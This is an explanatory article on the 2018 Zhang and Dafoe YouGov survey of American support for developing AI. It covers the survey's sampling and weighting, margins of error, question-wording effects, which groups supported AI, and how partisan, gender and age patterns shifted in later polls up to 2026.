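# American public support for developing AI: the Zhang and Dafoe survey of 2018

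## How the survey was done and what it found

In June 2018, 2,000 American adults answered an online survey that included a question about how much they supported or opposed developing artificial intelligence (AI). About 41% supported it and 22% opposed it. The rest took neither side or did not know. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) published the result the following January in *Artificial Intelligence*.

Baobao Zhang was then a doctoral candidate in political science at Yale and a research affiliate of the Center for the Governance of AI. Allan Dafoe directed the Center, part of the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. The polling firm YouGov conducted the interviews between June 6 and June 14, 2018. The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund and Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, funded the survey. In the Center's *Executive summary*, Zhang and Dafoe write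 that technologists and policymakers had begun to discuss AI more often, but that public opinion had shaped little of the discussion. They expected the public to gain influence, as it had over immigration and trade policy, and wanted to know more about what people thought. They chose breadth over depth, so besides support for developing AI, they asked about job automation, trust in institutions and relations with China.

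Zhang and Dafoe registered their planned analysis in advance on the Open Science Framework, a public archive for research plans. Registration keeps researchers from trying one analysis after another until something looks statistically significant. It matters more for the report's comparisons between groups than for the 41%, which involves few analytical choices, and it doesn't affect who took the survey or how the question was worded. The responses and analysis code are on the Harvard Dataverse, a public data archive, so anyone can recompute the figures. Zhang and Dafoe's later conference paper, *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the same 2,000 respondents.

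### From a volunteer panel to a national sample

YouGov draws its respondents from an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take surveys. The main online alternative is a probability-based panel, whose organizers recruit at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, typically by writing to home addresses. They know each address's chance of being chosen, though not the chance that the person living there will agree to join. Nobody knows the chance of selection for an opt-in panel, so its users have to adjust the sample statistically afterward to make it resemble the country. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix A* describes how YouGov did this in 2018.

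YouGov first used the 2016 American Community Survey, a very large yearly survey by the U.S. Census Bureau, to build a sampling frame, which is a template of the adult population. It sorted the people in that survey into strata and drew records at random from each stratum, using the survey's weights to set each record's chance of selection. The people in these records were not given the AI survey.

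YouGov then interviewed 2,387 panel members, matched them to the frame on gender, age, race and education, and kept 2,000, discarding about one in six. Matching aims to pair each person in the frame with a similar respondent from the panel, such as one white man in his sixties who finished high school with another. The technique is older than online polling. A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the profession's main body in the United States, noted in AAPOR (2013) that researchers had used it for many years in observational studies before others recommended it for opt-in panels.

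Matching is never perfect, so YouGov then weighted the 2,000 respondents. It pooled them with the frame and used logistic regression to estimate each person's propensity score, which is the probability that someone of that age, gender, race or ethnicity, years of education and region belongs to the frame rather than the panel sample. YouGov divided the frame's scores into ten equal groups and weighted the respondents so that each group made up a tenth of the weighted sample. If one group held only 8% of the respondents, for instance, each of them would count 1.25 times.

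A final adjustment, called post-stratification, matched the sample to the population on the 2016 presidential vote, which the earlier steps had not used, and on the combination of gender, age, race and education. With two categories for gender and four for each of the others, there were 128 possible combinations. Matching combinations is stricter than matching each trait separately, since a sample can have the right number of women and the right number of graduates but too few women graduates.

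The report calls the survey "nationally representative", meaning that the sample resembles the country on these characteristics. That it also resembles the country in other ways is an assumption. If people who join survey panels are more at ease with technology than others of the same age, sex, race, schooling and vote, the procedure would not correct for that, and the survey would overstate support for AI. OPRE (2024), a research office in the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, describes a harder problem. Propensity models rely on the assumption that everyone has some chance of ending up in the sample, but people without internet access have none, and neither do the many others who would never join a panel.

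### The answers

Respondents read a short definition of AI with five examples of its use, then chose one of six answers. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* gives the weighted and unweighted results and the numbers the researchers assigned to the answers to compute averages.

| Answer | Score | Weighted % | Unweighted % | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 2 | 12.58 | 12.65 | 253 |
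| Somewhat support | 1 | 28.36 | 28.65 | 573 |
| Neither support nor oppose | 0 | 27.84 | 27.60 | 552 |
| Somewhat oppose | −1 | 12.79 | 12.75 | 255 |
| Strongly oppose | −2 | 8.90 | 9.05 | 181 |
| I don't know | none | 9.54 | 9.30 | 186 |

The 41% is the sum of the first two weighted figures, 12.58 and 28.36, which comes to 40.94. The 22% is 12.79 plus 8.90, or 21.69. Subtracting one sum from the other gives net support of about 19 points. (The rounded figures of 41, 28, 22 and 10 add up to 101, but only because of the rounding.)

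Weighting barely changed these results. Without it, support would be 41.3% and opposition 21.8%, and the share choosing any one answer would change by no more than 0.3 points. This is mildly reassuring, because the result does not depend on a few heavily weighted people. But matching had already balanced the sample on most of the same traits, so a small effect is roughly what one would expect, and it does not show that panel members think like everyone else.

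Supporters of developing AI made up 41% of the sample, which was a plurality but not a majority. They outnumbered both the opponents and the neutral respondents. Excluding people who answered "I don't know" raises support only to 45%. Excluding the neutral respondents as well raises it to about 65%, but that figure describes only the people who took a side. The Center for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI* calls the supporters a "substantial minority" and the opponents a "smaller minority."

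The plurality in support depends on combining "strongly support" and "somewhat support". "Somewhat support" alone led "neither support nor oppose" by half a percentage point, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance.

An average over the whole scale uses the strength of opinion as well as its direction. Multiply each percentage by its score, add up, and divide by the 90.47% who gave an answer on the scale:

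(2 × 12.58 + 28.36 − 12.79 − 2 × 8.90) ÷ 90.47 ≈ 0.25

Respondents with an opinion, counting neutrality as an opinion, therefore averaged 0.25, a quarter of the way from neutral to "somewhat support". This looks weaker than a 19-point lead partly because opponents felt more strongly. About 41% of them chose the stronger of their two answers, against 31% of supporters. Counting "I don't know" as zero would make little difference, lowering the mean to 0.23. Zhang and Dafoe generally replaced it with the overall average, which doesn't change the mean. The mean doesn't show how opinions were distributed, though. A country with three quarters of its people neutral, one quarter mildly in favor and no opponents would also score 0.25.

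### How far off the figures could be

The usual margin of error describes how much a percentage would vary if pollsters repeatedly drew random samples from the same population. For a simple random sample, in which everyone has the same chance of selection, the 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share and n the number of people sampled. With p at 0.41 and n at 2,000, the margin is ±2.2 points, a range of roughly 39% to 43%.

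Net support has a wider margin of error because a respondent who switches from opposing to supporting changes the difference between the two groups by two people. The formula becomes 1.96 times the square root of (a + b − (a − b)²)/n, where a is the share in support and b is the share opposed. With a = 0.409 and b = 0.217, this gives ±3.4 points around the 19-point lead. Given these margins, chance alone could not plausibly have produced the lead or hidden a majority in support.

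Weighting widens both ranges, because a respondent who counts as three people still provides only one person's information. AAPOR (2016), in guidance on opt-in and other non-random samples, warns that the simple formula usually gives too small a margin. It describes a common correction, which is to multiply the margin by √(1 + (s/m)²), where s is the standard deviation of the weights and m is their mean. In YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023), a later poll of 2,000 people from the same kind of panel, the weights had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.627, so the factor was 1.18 and a margin of ±2.2 became ±2.6. If the 2018 weights were about as uneven, the margin on the 41% would be closer to ±2.5 and the margin on net support about ±4.

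Adjustments also reduce the precision of polls from probability-based panels, sometimes by more. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they left 1,330 interviews with about the precision of 790 from a simple random sample. Pew Research Center found that discarding interviews during matching usually increases the margin of error, as does adjusting for more variables.

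All of these ranges depend on the assumption that the weighted estimate is right on average. AAPOR asks pollsters to state that assumption and to say whether anyone has checked it, for example against official records. Its current rules, in *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), allow a survey like this one to report a measure of precision only if the pollster also describes in detail the model behind it and how the assumptions were validated. The 2018 appendix describes the weights and standard errors adequately, but it contains no such check.

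The best evidence on how wrong the assumption can be comes from polls on other subjects. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* describes a 2021 study that gave the same questionnaire to nearly 30,000 adults from three opt-in and three probability-based panels. It compared their answers with 28 official benchmarks on topics such as voting, health and work. The opt-in samples were off by 5.8 percentage points on average, and the probability-based panels by 2.6. Much of the opt-in error seemed to come from people who made little effort to answer truthfully and tended to say "yes" regardless of the question. A similar habit could inflate measured support for developing AI.

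The 5.8-point figure can't be taken as the 2018 survey's error, because Pew kept the suppliers anonymous, applied its own weighting instead of YouGov's matching, and tested facts about people's lives, which have a true value. Panels also differ in quality, and YouGov itself reports that its sample did best of the nine opt-in samples in an earlier Pew test. Dutwin (2025), who runs a competing probability-based panel at the research organization NORC, grants that opt-in polls often come close to the benchmarks for the country as a whole, but says they become less stable within particular groups.

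Dominitz and Manski (2024) propose that pollsters report a "total" margin of error based on mean square error, which adds the square of any bias to the variance from sampling. As a rough guide, using the 2023 weights as a stand-in gives the 41% a sampling standard error of about 1.3 points. If the largest plausible bias were 5.8 points, the combined figure would be about 5.9, almost all of it from bias, so interviewing another 10,000 people from the same panel would hardly reduce it. Question wording adds further uncertainty that cannot be calculated from the sample, since the same 2,000 people would have answered a differently phrased question differently.

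Zhang and Dafoe called their findings "more suggestive than conclusive" and mostly kept to reporting them. Still, the finding that supporters outnumbered opponents but fell short of a majority is more reliable than the exact percentages. For a majority of American adults to have been in favor, the survey would have to have understated support by about nine points. For supporters not to have outnumbered opponents, it would have to have overstated support and understated opposition by nearly ten points each. Errors that large are well above the average Pew found for opt-in samples, but each of the three samples Pew tested was off by more than five points on at least 11 of the 28 benchmarks.

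## What respondents were told and asked

Respondents rated five global risks, picked out technologies that use AI, described their computing background and read a short text about AI before they were asked whether they supported developing it. Zhang and Dafoe print the questions in roughly the order respondents saw them.

### The questions that came first

The survey opened with global risks, meaning events that could seriously harm at least a tenth of the world's population. Each person was given five risks drawn from a list of 15, which included weapons of mass destruction, water crises, terrorism and recession, and estimated how likely each was within ten years and how much damage it would do. 573 people, 29% of the sample, rated "harmful consequences of artificial intelligence". The draw apparently did not give every risk the same chance, since 1,073 people rated food crises and an even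 draw would have given about 667 for each risk.

The people who rated AI put its chance of causing widespread harm at 45% on average, level with synthetic biology and below everything else on the list. They rated the potential damage at 2.29 on average, on a scale from 0 (minimal) to 4 (catastrophic), and only failure to address climate change scored lower.

Respondents were then asked which of ten technologies use AI, automation, machine learning or robotics. Each person saw only one of those four terms, chosen at random and not defined. Of the 493 who saw "artificial intelligence", 64% ticked social robots, 63% virtual assistants such as Siri, and 56% driverless vehicles. Only 36% ticked Google Search, 29% Google Translate and 28% recommendations from Netflix or Amazon, although all of these use AI. Carelessness explains some of this, since nearly a third of the people asked about robotics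 failed to tick industrial robots, and Zhang and Dafoe found that people who rushed through the survey ticked fewer boxes. Even so, many respondents seem to have associated AI more with machines that move or talk than with software that sorts and predicts.

The last question before the preamble was about computer science courses, degrees and programming experience, and 64% of respondents had none. Saying so may have made some of them more willing to answer "I don't know" to the questions that followed, but the survey didn't test this.

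### The preamble and the question

The preamble defined AI as computer systems that do tasks or make decisions that usually take human intelligence, and that can do so without explicit human instructions. It then gave five examples of existing uses, drawn at random from a list of 14. Two uses on the list were medical (diagnosing diseases such as skin cancer and predicting who is at risk of disease), and three involved predicting what people will search for, buy or watch online. The others were blocking spam, spotting abusive messages, detecting plagiarism in essays, categorizing photos and videos, identifying people from their photos, translating, doing legal research, helping to run factories and warehouses, and playing computer games.

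Most of these are useful or mundane. A few might worry people, because identifying faces suggests surveillance, automated warehouses suggest lost jobs, and predicting purchases suggests a loss of privacy. If every item was equally likely to be drawn, the chance of seeing none of those three was 23% (462 in 2,002), so about three quarters of respondents saw at least one.

Sorting the examples into pleasant and worrying ones involves guesswork, though. Scherer (2017), in *Poll Shows Strong Support for AI Regulation*, reports that 65% of Americans in a poll the year before were uncomfortable with delegating medical diagnosis to AI and only 27% were comfortable, even though diagnosing disease looks like one of the most appealing uses on the list.

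The list did not include weapons, driverless cars, or AI that helps decide whom to hire or how long to imprison someone. Questions about the problems these uses could cause came later in the survey. The list also left out chatbots that write text on request, which were not yet in public use; ChatGPT was released four years later. It did include detecting plagiarism in essays. After reading the list, respondents who had been thinking about robots may have thought instead of spam filters and film recommendations.

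Respondents then answered the question "How much do you support or oppose the development of AI?" The wording includes both "support" and "oppose", so a habit of saying yes does not favor either answer. But it doesn't define "development". Someone who wants better cancer screening and someone who wants superhuman machines as soon as possible could both answer "strongly support". Someone who wants the screening but dreads the machines has to combine those views into one answer. The question also offers no alternative, such as slower development, and mentions no drawbacks.

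The question also doesn't specify who would develop AI. That could matter, because in the same survey 49% had at least a fair amount of confidence in the U.S. military to develop AI in the public's interest, compared with 19% for Facebook. But in their later paper, Zhang and Dafoe found that a person's trust in these institutions did not predict general support for developing AI. Perhaps few respondents had a particular developer in mind. The finding doesn't show how they would have answered a question about AI development by Facebook.

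### What could have moved the answers

People's answers can change with how a question is phrased (a wording effect) or with which questions came before it (an order effect). In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of the polling, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame their questions, and report that support varies widely with the application. Some such effect probably influenced the 2018 result, but its size is unknown and its direction is unclear.

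The examples probably raised support on balance, since most of them are benign. The phrase "without explicit human instructions" may have lowered it. The risk questions may have lowered support by making respondents warier, especially the 573 who had just rated harm from AI, or raised it by making a translation program seem harmless compared with nuclear war.

Because the items each respondent saw were randomly assigned, the data allow a partial test of their effect on support. If the public files record each person's items, anyone could compare support among the 573 with support among the other 1,427, or compare people who saw a given application with people who did not. Zhang and Dafoe report no such comparison, and no published reanalysis appears to have made one, so these effects are unmeasured. Before adjusting for weighting, the margin of error on the difference between the 573 and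 everyone else is about ±5 points, so the test would probably detect an effect of seven points but could easily miss one of three. And since every respondent saw five risks and five applications, the data can't show how people would have answered without seeing any.

Most of the survey's experiments on other questions found little effect. When Zhang and Dafoe asked whether automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminate, adding a horizon of 10, 20 or 50 years made no detectable difference. They also varied what people read before saying whether the U.S. should invest more in military AI. One group read that an arms race with China could lead to catastrophic accidents, and read a warning from Elon Musk about a third world war. In that group, 46% agreed with investing more and 20% disagreed, compared with 49% and 14% of people who had read neither. The same text with a quotation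 from Stephen Hawking instead of Musk had no detectable effect. Since a paragraph about catastrophe moved opinion by a few points at most, five short examples may not have moved it far. This is only a hint, because people may hold firmer views on military spending than on "the development of AI".

Respondents had two ways to avoid taking a side, the middle option and "I don't know", and 37% used one of them. Without those options, some of these respondents would have chosen support and others opposition. If they had all chosen the same side, support could have reached 78% or opposition 59%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the range shows how much the level of support depends on the answers a pollster offers. The middle option also combines people who feel torn about AI with people who don't care about it.

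### The same question about more powerful machines

Near the end of the survey, respondents answered the same question about high-level machine intelligence, which the survey defined as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. Support fell to 31% and opposition rose to 27%, with 29% neutral and 12% unsure. Support exceeded opposition by 4 points, compared with 19 for AI.

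The averages show the same drop. The same calculation as for AI, with 87.97% choosing an answer on the scale, gives:

(2 × 7.78 + 23.58 − 16.19 − 2 × 11.02) ÷ 87.97 ≈ 0.01

The mean for AI was about 0.25, so the difference is 0.24, with a margin of error of ±0.04. Moving about one respondent in four down one step, for instance from "somewhat support" to neutral, would produce a gap of that size.

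The two answers had a correlation of 0.61, where 1 would mean that each perfectly predicted the other. People who favored developing AI therefore tended to favor high-level machine intelligence too. But one answer accounts for only about 37% of the variation in the other (0.61 squared), so many people evidently treated the two questions as different.

This is good evidence that the object named in the question matters, though it isn't a controlled experiment. Everyone answered the question about AI first. Before the second question, they had considered problems such as surveillance and cyberattacks, read about an arms race and thought about job losses. The second question also came without a list of helpful applications. Any of these differences could have lowered support. To isolate the effect of the object, the researchers would have had to give each question to a random half of the sample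 at the same point in the survey.

In a follow-up question, respondents predicted the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence on humanity. About 27% expected a good outcome and 34% a bad one, including 12% who chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction". Since 31% supported developing the technology, some supporters did not expect a good outcome.

### Support alongside caution

Just after the question about support, respondents said whether they agreed that AI, robots, or AI and robots "require careful management". Each person saw one of the three versions, and the wording made no detectable difference to the answers. Across all three, 82% agreed, 6% disagreed and the rest did not know.

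In the survey, 41% of respondents supported developing AI and 82% agreed that it should be carefully managed. Even if everyone who was opposed, neutral or unsure about development agreed with careful management, they would make up only 59% of the sample. At least 23% of the sample, more than half of the supporters, must therefore have held both views.

However, the 82% who agreed were not necessarily alarmed. Few people would deny that a powerful technology needs careful management, and the statement doesn't specify who would manage it or how. The question's format also favored agreement. Respondents reacted to a single statement and had no middle option, so someone with a mild leaning had to agree, disagree or say they didn't know. Zhang and Dafoe copied the question from a 2017 European Union survey, in which 88% agreed.

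### Two earlier polls with different questions

Zhang and Dafoe compared their result with two other polls. In 2017, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 2,200 American adults and found that just over half supported continuing research on AI (*What Americans Are Most Worried About When It Comes to Robots*, 2017). A 2018 poll by Northeastern University and Gallup asked what effect AI would have on how people work and live over the next ten years.

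| Poll | Subject | Favorable | Unfavorable | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult, 2017 | Continuing AI research | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| Zhang and Dafoe, 2018 | Developing AI | 41% | 22% | 37% |
| Northeastern and Gallup, 2018 | Effect of AI on work and life | 77% | 23% | 0% |

Support was ten points lower in 2018 than in 2017, but opposition was also nine points lower, so net support was almost the same, at 19 points compared with 20. This pattern would be likely if only the 2018 survey offered a middle option and similar numbers from both sides chose it, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean that public support fell by ten points.

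Morning Consult's usual format fits that explanation. Its *National Tracking Poll #170401* (2017), a survey of registered voters from the same spring, asked about President Trump's performance with four answers from "strongly approve" to "strongly disapprove", plus "Don't Know / No Opinion". If the AI question had the same format, the remaining 18% are people who gave no opinion. But "continuing research" is a milder proposal than "development", and the two polls used different samples, so the answer options may not fully explain the difference.

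Scherer reports that 50% of respondents to Morning Consult's poll agreed that AI is humanity's greatest existential threat, about the same share as supported more research into it, and that 71% wanted national regulation. They split evenly, 39% to 39%, on whether to increase or decrease reliance on AI. When told that robots can cause mass unemployment, 51% said this made them less likely to support further research, but 31% said it made them more likely. The 31% figure is odd enough to suggest that some people were simply restating their general opinion of AI. An experiment that gives the information to some people and withholds it from others would measure its effect much better.

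The Northeastern and Gallup result is less comparable. Its 77% combines people who expected a "very positive" effect with those who expected a "mostly positive" one, and its 23% combines the two negative answers. These add up to 100%, so either the poll had no neutral or "don't know" answer or the published percentages exclude people who gave one. The poll also asked what effect people expected AI to have, while the support item asked whether they supported developing it. Someone could expect AI to improve life overall but still oppose developing it, perhaps because they expect to lose their own job.

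## Which groups supported AI development, and what has changed since

In 2018, support for developing AI was nearly twice as common in some groups as in others. The table shows the main gaps that the Center for the Governance of AI reported, with each group's unweighted size and a margin of error calculated with the simple formula.

| Group | Support | Respondents | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
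| Four-year college degree | 57% | 613 | ±3.9 |
| High school or less | 29% | 742 | ±3.3 |
| Household income above $100,000 | 59% | 300 | ±5.6 |
| Household income below $30,000 | 33% | 531 | ±4.0 |
| Computer science or programming experience | 58% | 735 | ±3.6 |
| No such experience | 31% | 1,265 | ±2.5 |
| Men | 47% | 952 | ±3.2 |
| Women | 35% | 1,048 | ±2.9 |

Only 300 respondents reported a household income above $100,000, so true support in that group could plausibly be between 53% and 65%, and uneven survey weights would widen that range by perhaps a fifth. Another 303 people declined to give their income. The smallest gap in the table, 12 points between men and women, has a margin of error of about ±4.3 points, so chance could not plausibly explain any of the four gaps. If panel members are more comfortable with technology than other Americans, and this difference is largest among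 those with little schooling, the true education gap is wider than the measured one.

### Holding other traits constant

These groups overlap. College graduates tend to earn more and are more likely to have learned programming, so the table can't show which of these traits is independently associated with support for AI. Zhang and Dafoe therefore ran a multiple linear regression on 11 traits. It estimates how much average support differs between people who differ on one trait but share the others.

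They first rescaled the answers to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. (The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average.) Before rescaling, one standard deviation was about 1.1 steps on the answer scale, so a coefficient of 0.30 means about a third of a step. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* lists the coefficients, and these are the main ones:

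| Trait | Compared with | Coefficient | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing experience | None | 0.30 | 0.06 | below 0.001 |
| Democrat | Republican | 0.20 | 0.06 | below 0.01 |
| College degree | High school or less | 0.18 | 0.06 | below 0.01 |
| Male | Female | 0.17 | 0.05 | below 0.001 |
| No religion | Christian | 0.16 | 0.05 | below 0.01 |
| Income above $100,000 | Below $30,000 | 0.16 | 0.08 | below 0.05 |
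| Age 38–53 | Age 18–37 | −0.16 | 0.06 | below 0.01 |
| Age 54–72 | Age 18–37 | −0.18 | 0.06 | below 0.01 |
| Age 73 and older | Age 18–37 | −0.16 | 0.10 | not significant |

A p-value below 0.05 means that a coefficient this far from zero would occur less than 5% of the time if the trait made no difference. The oldest group differs from the youngest as much as people aged 38 to 53 do, but it contains only 176 people, too few to rule out chance. The income result is the weakest of the significant ones, with a coefficient only twice its standard error. Because the model estimates 19 coefficients, about one would pass the 5% test by chance even if no trait mattered. Race, employment and being a born-again Christian made no detectable difference.

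Zhang and Dafoe's summary says the gaps by education, income, computing experience and sex are "not easily explained away by other characteristics." All four remain in the regression, but education matters much less than it appears to in the raw figures. Support differed by 28 percentage points between college graduates and people with no more than a high school education, more than twice the gap between men and women, but the regression coefficients for education and sex are almost equal. Much of the education gap probably comes from other things graduates have in common, such as programming experience and higher incomes. This is especially true of people with a degree in computer science or engineering. Of this group, 56% supported developing AI, but the degree adds only 0.05 standard deviations to support after controlling for college education and computing experience.

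Judging from the model's overall test statistic, the 11 traits together account for only about a tenth of the variation in people's answers, so most disagreement about AI was among people with similar traits.

To see how the coefficients add up, take a white woman under 38 who is a Republican and a Christian, though not born-again. She has no job, no education beyond high school and no computing experience, and her household earns less than $30,000. She falls in the comparison category on every trait, so the model predicts a score of −0.27, which is its starting value (the intercept). Changing her sex, party, education, income, religion and computing experience to the more supportive categories gives:

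−0.27 + 0.17 + 0.20 + 0.18 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.30 = 0.90

On the original scale, where 0 is neutral and 1 is "somewhat support", the sum is about −0.05 for the first person and about 1.24 for the second. This assumes that each trait goes with the same difference in support for everyone, for example that programming experience goes with the same extra support among women as among men. Both results are averages, and respondents with these traits gave answers all along the scale.

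### Low support was not opposition

The first person in that example has almost every trait that goes with low support, but is predicted to be neutral. News coverage sometimes mistook this neutrality for opposition. In January 2019, Axios' *America is split over advancing artificial intelligence* reported the 41% support figure and added, "That leaves a lot of other people opposing it". It named women, low-wage earners, people without a college education or coding experience, Republicans and people aged 73 or older.

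But most of the people who did not support developing AI were neutral or unsure. The report's text gives no figures for opposition within each group, but the totals limit how high it could be. Only 436 of the 2,000 respondents were opposed. Even if all of them had lacked computing experience, which is hardly possible, they would have made up about 34% of the 1,265 people in that group. Since 31% of the group supported developing AI, at least a third must have been neutral or unsure. The same reasoning puts the neutral or unsure share of women at 23% or more, and it was almost certainly higher. Both calculations ignore the survey weights.

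Axios correctly reported that these groups were less enthusiastic and that few of their members design AI systems. It also described them as the people "most likely to be adversely affected". Zhang and Dafoe had suggested something similar, but only as a possible explanation for their lower enthusiasm.

### Did exposure to automation explain the pattern?

Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people whose jobs are easier to automate are less keen on AI. They cite an analysis by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which found that in developed countries women, people with little education and low-income workers hold jobs at higher risk of automation. They also cite a 2018 poll in which 19% of Americans earning less than $50,000 thought they were likely to lose their job to automation, compared with 8% of those earning more than $100,000. On the whole, the groups at greater risk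 did support AI less.

This correlation between groups doesn't show that the risk of automation caused the differences in support. The regression doesn't account for people's occupations or how easily a machine could do their work, and some of its results fit the explanation poorly. About half the sample had no job, but support was practically the same among people with and without one (a difference of 0.03). People aged 73 and older, most of whom have little to lose at work, were no more supportive than the middle-aged. It also isn't obvious why the risk of automation would separate Democrats from Republicans, or Christians from the non-religious, when education and income are equal. The Center for the Governance of AI cites research showing that women were also more wary than men of genetically modified food, pesticides, nuclear power and fracking, which a general caution about technology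 would explain better than fear of losing one's job to a machine.

The 2018 question about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that would do almost every job, including those of graduates, allows another rough test of whether graduates liked AI because they thought their own work was safe. If they did, their extra support should shrink for such machines, and it fell from 0.18 standard deviations to practically zero. But the other gaps barely narrowed. Zhang and Dafoe found that 47% of people with household incomes above $100,000 supported developing high-level machine intelligence, compared with 24% of those below $30,000, and that 45% of people with computing experience did, compared with 23% of those without. Programmers would presumably lose their jobs to such machines too. Perhaps people who like technology are more likely both to learn programming and to favor AI, which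 would produce that gap even if job security played no role.

The groups that most fear automation may also have changed since 2018. In an undated poll, the research firm Public First found that Americans with a bachelor's or master's degree were slightly more likely than those with only a high school education to think AI could do their job within 20 years. If exposure to automation drives opinion, the education gap in support for AI should have narrowed. Comparing people in similar jobs with different exposure would test this better than comparing broad groups.

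### Women remain more wary than men

Later polls asked different questions from the 2018 survey, so they can show which groups are more supportive of AI development, but not how much the gaps between them have changed. Men were more supportive than women in 2018 and still are. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) reports the responses of 8,551 Americans, recruited at about 11 a day since April 2024, to a statement supporting further development of AI. On a scale from −3 to +3, men averaged 1.34 and women 0.67.

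Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) shows the same pattern in a probability-based panel. In February 2026, 68% of women and 58% of men said AI was advancing too quickly, and 11% of women and 22% of men expected it to be good for society.

Lack of experience with AI doesn't seem to explain the gap in support between men and women. In 2024, 39% of men and 28% of women had used a chatbot, but by 2026 50% of men and 47% of women had. Men are still more likely to use chatbots daily (27% against 20%) and to have heard a lot about AI. In 2018, though, the gap in support remained after the regression held computing experience constant.

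Jones found that each extra point of willingness to take risks, on a scale from 0 to 10, was associated with about 0.2 more support. If men in the sample were more willing to take risks, that could explain some of their enthusiasm, but Jones reports the results for sex and risk separately.

### The parties changed places

In 2018, Democrats were more supportive than Republicans with similar traits. In Jones's survey, Republicans overtook Democrats in December 2024 and have stayed ahead since.

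Other polls show a similar change, though its timing depends on the question. Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say it did. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that the share among Democrats rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025. Among Republicans, it fell nine points after 2023, to 50%.

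By September 2026, Democrats were much more worried about AI than Republicans were. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes an AP-NORC poll from that month in which 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. In the same month, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. Since most Republicans also thought AI was moving too fast, the parties disagree more about how much to worry than about whether to worry.

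The 2018 coefficient compares people alike in age, education and other traits, while these later figures compare all Democrats with all Republicans. That difference could exaggerate the reversal, but Axios listed Republicans among the less supportive groups in 2018, so the raw figures probably also showed less support among Republicans than Democrats, as the coefficient did.

Jones offers three guesses about the cause. Republicans may have warmed to AI as it became more commercial. Democrats may have lost enthusiasm as Elon Musk became more closely associated with it. Or people may see more to gain from a powerful new technology when their party is in government, which would fit a crossover just after the November 2024 election.

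Some evidence supports the last idea. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) shows that 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively in 2024, under President Biden. In February 2026, under President Trump, the figures were 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats. These figures measure trust in the government, however, and people can distrust the regulator without wanting AI development to stop.

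Confidence in companies also changed, even though the election did not change who controlled them. In 2024, about 60% of both Republicans and Democrats doubted that U.S. companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Two years later, 53% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats did. This could reflect Musk, commercialization, or the industry's ties to the new administration.

The 2018 survey fits poorly with the idea that people support AI more when their party is in power. Republicans then held the presidency and both houses of Congress, yet Democrats were more supportive of AI. The idea could still hold if AI was not yet a political issue, so that party leaders gave their supporters no guidance on it. The Washington Times (2026) links the recent shift to an administration that has promoted AI and loosened oversight of it. In this slightly different explanation, voters adopt their leaders' positions.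 A future Republican president who distrusted AI would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

### Young adults lost their enthusiasm

In 2018, adults under 38 were about 0.17 standard deviations more supportive of developing AI than those aged 38 to 72. Young adults later lost most of that relative enthusiasm. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the share of each age group who felt more concerned than excited about AI, and the share who expected it to lead to fewer U.S. jobs over the next 20 years.

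| Age | More concerned, 2021 | More concerned, 2024 | More concerned, 2026 | Fewer jobs, 2024 | Fewer jobs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 39% | 55% | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 47% | 51% | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 56% | 47% | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and older | 43% | 59% | 59% | 58% | 63% |

In 2021, adults under 30 were the least concerned group, 12 points below people aged 65 and older. By 2026 the difference was 4 points, and the share of under-30s who were more excited than concerned had fallen from 25% to 11%.

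Jones found a similar change in support for development. Support fell more slowly among older people, with the yearly decline 0.092 scale points smaller for each additional decade of age. The decline was therefore about 0.37 points a year faster for a 25-year-old than for a 65-year-old, enough to turn a small lead in support among the young into a deficit fairly quickly. The estimate for the oldest respondents is uncertain because only 412 people were 65 or older.

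Worry about jobs is a plausible cause. Across all four age groups, the more expectations of job losses rose between 2024 and 2026, the more concern rose. But there are only four groups, each figure has a margin of error of several points, and a more negative view of AI in general could have caused both changes.

Some of the shift also comes from younger people reaching adulthood. Most of the adults under 30 whom Pew interviewed in 2026 were children in 2018, and people who were under 38 in the 2018 survey are now roughly 26 to 45. Many of them are in Pew's 30-to-49 group, where concern rose by 17 points after 2021, compared with 24 points among adults under 30.

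## How later polls compare

Since 2018, pollsters have mostly asked Americans other questions about AI, such as whether it is developing too fast or whether it worries them. People who support developing AI may still worry about it or want it developed more slowly. The polls below are listed by how closely their questions resemble the 2018 survey's question about support for developing AI.

### Support for development and research

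Jones modeled his surveys on Zhang and Dafoe's question. From 2020 to 2022 he asked Americans every week, "How much do you oppose or support the development of Artificial Intelligence?" Answers ran from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). In 82 weeks the average never fell below 4, the midpoint. In April 2022 it was 4.48, with a 95% range of 4.12 to 4.83.

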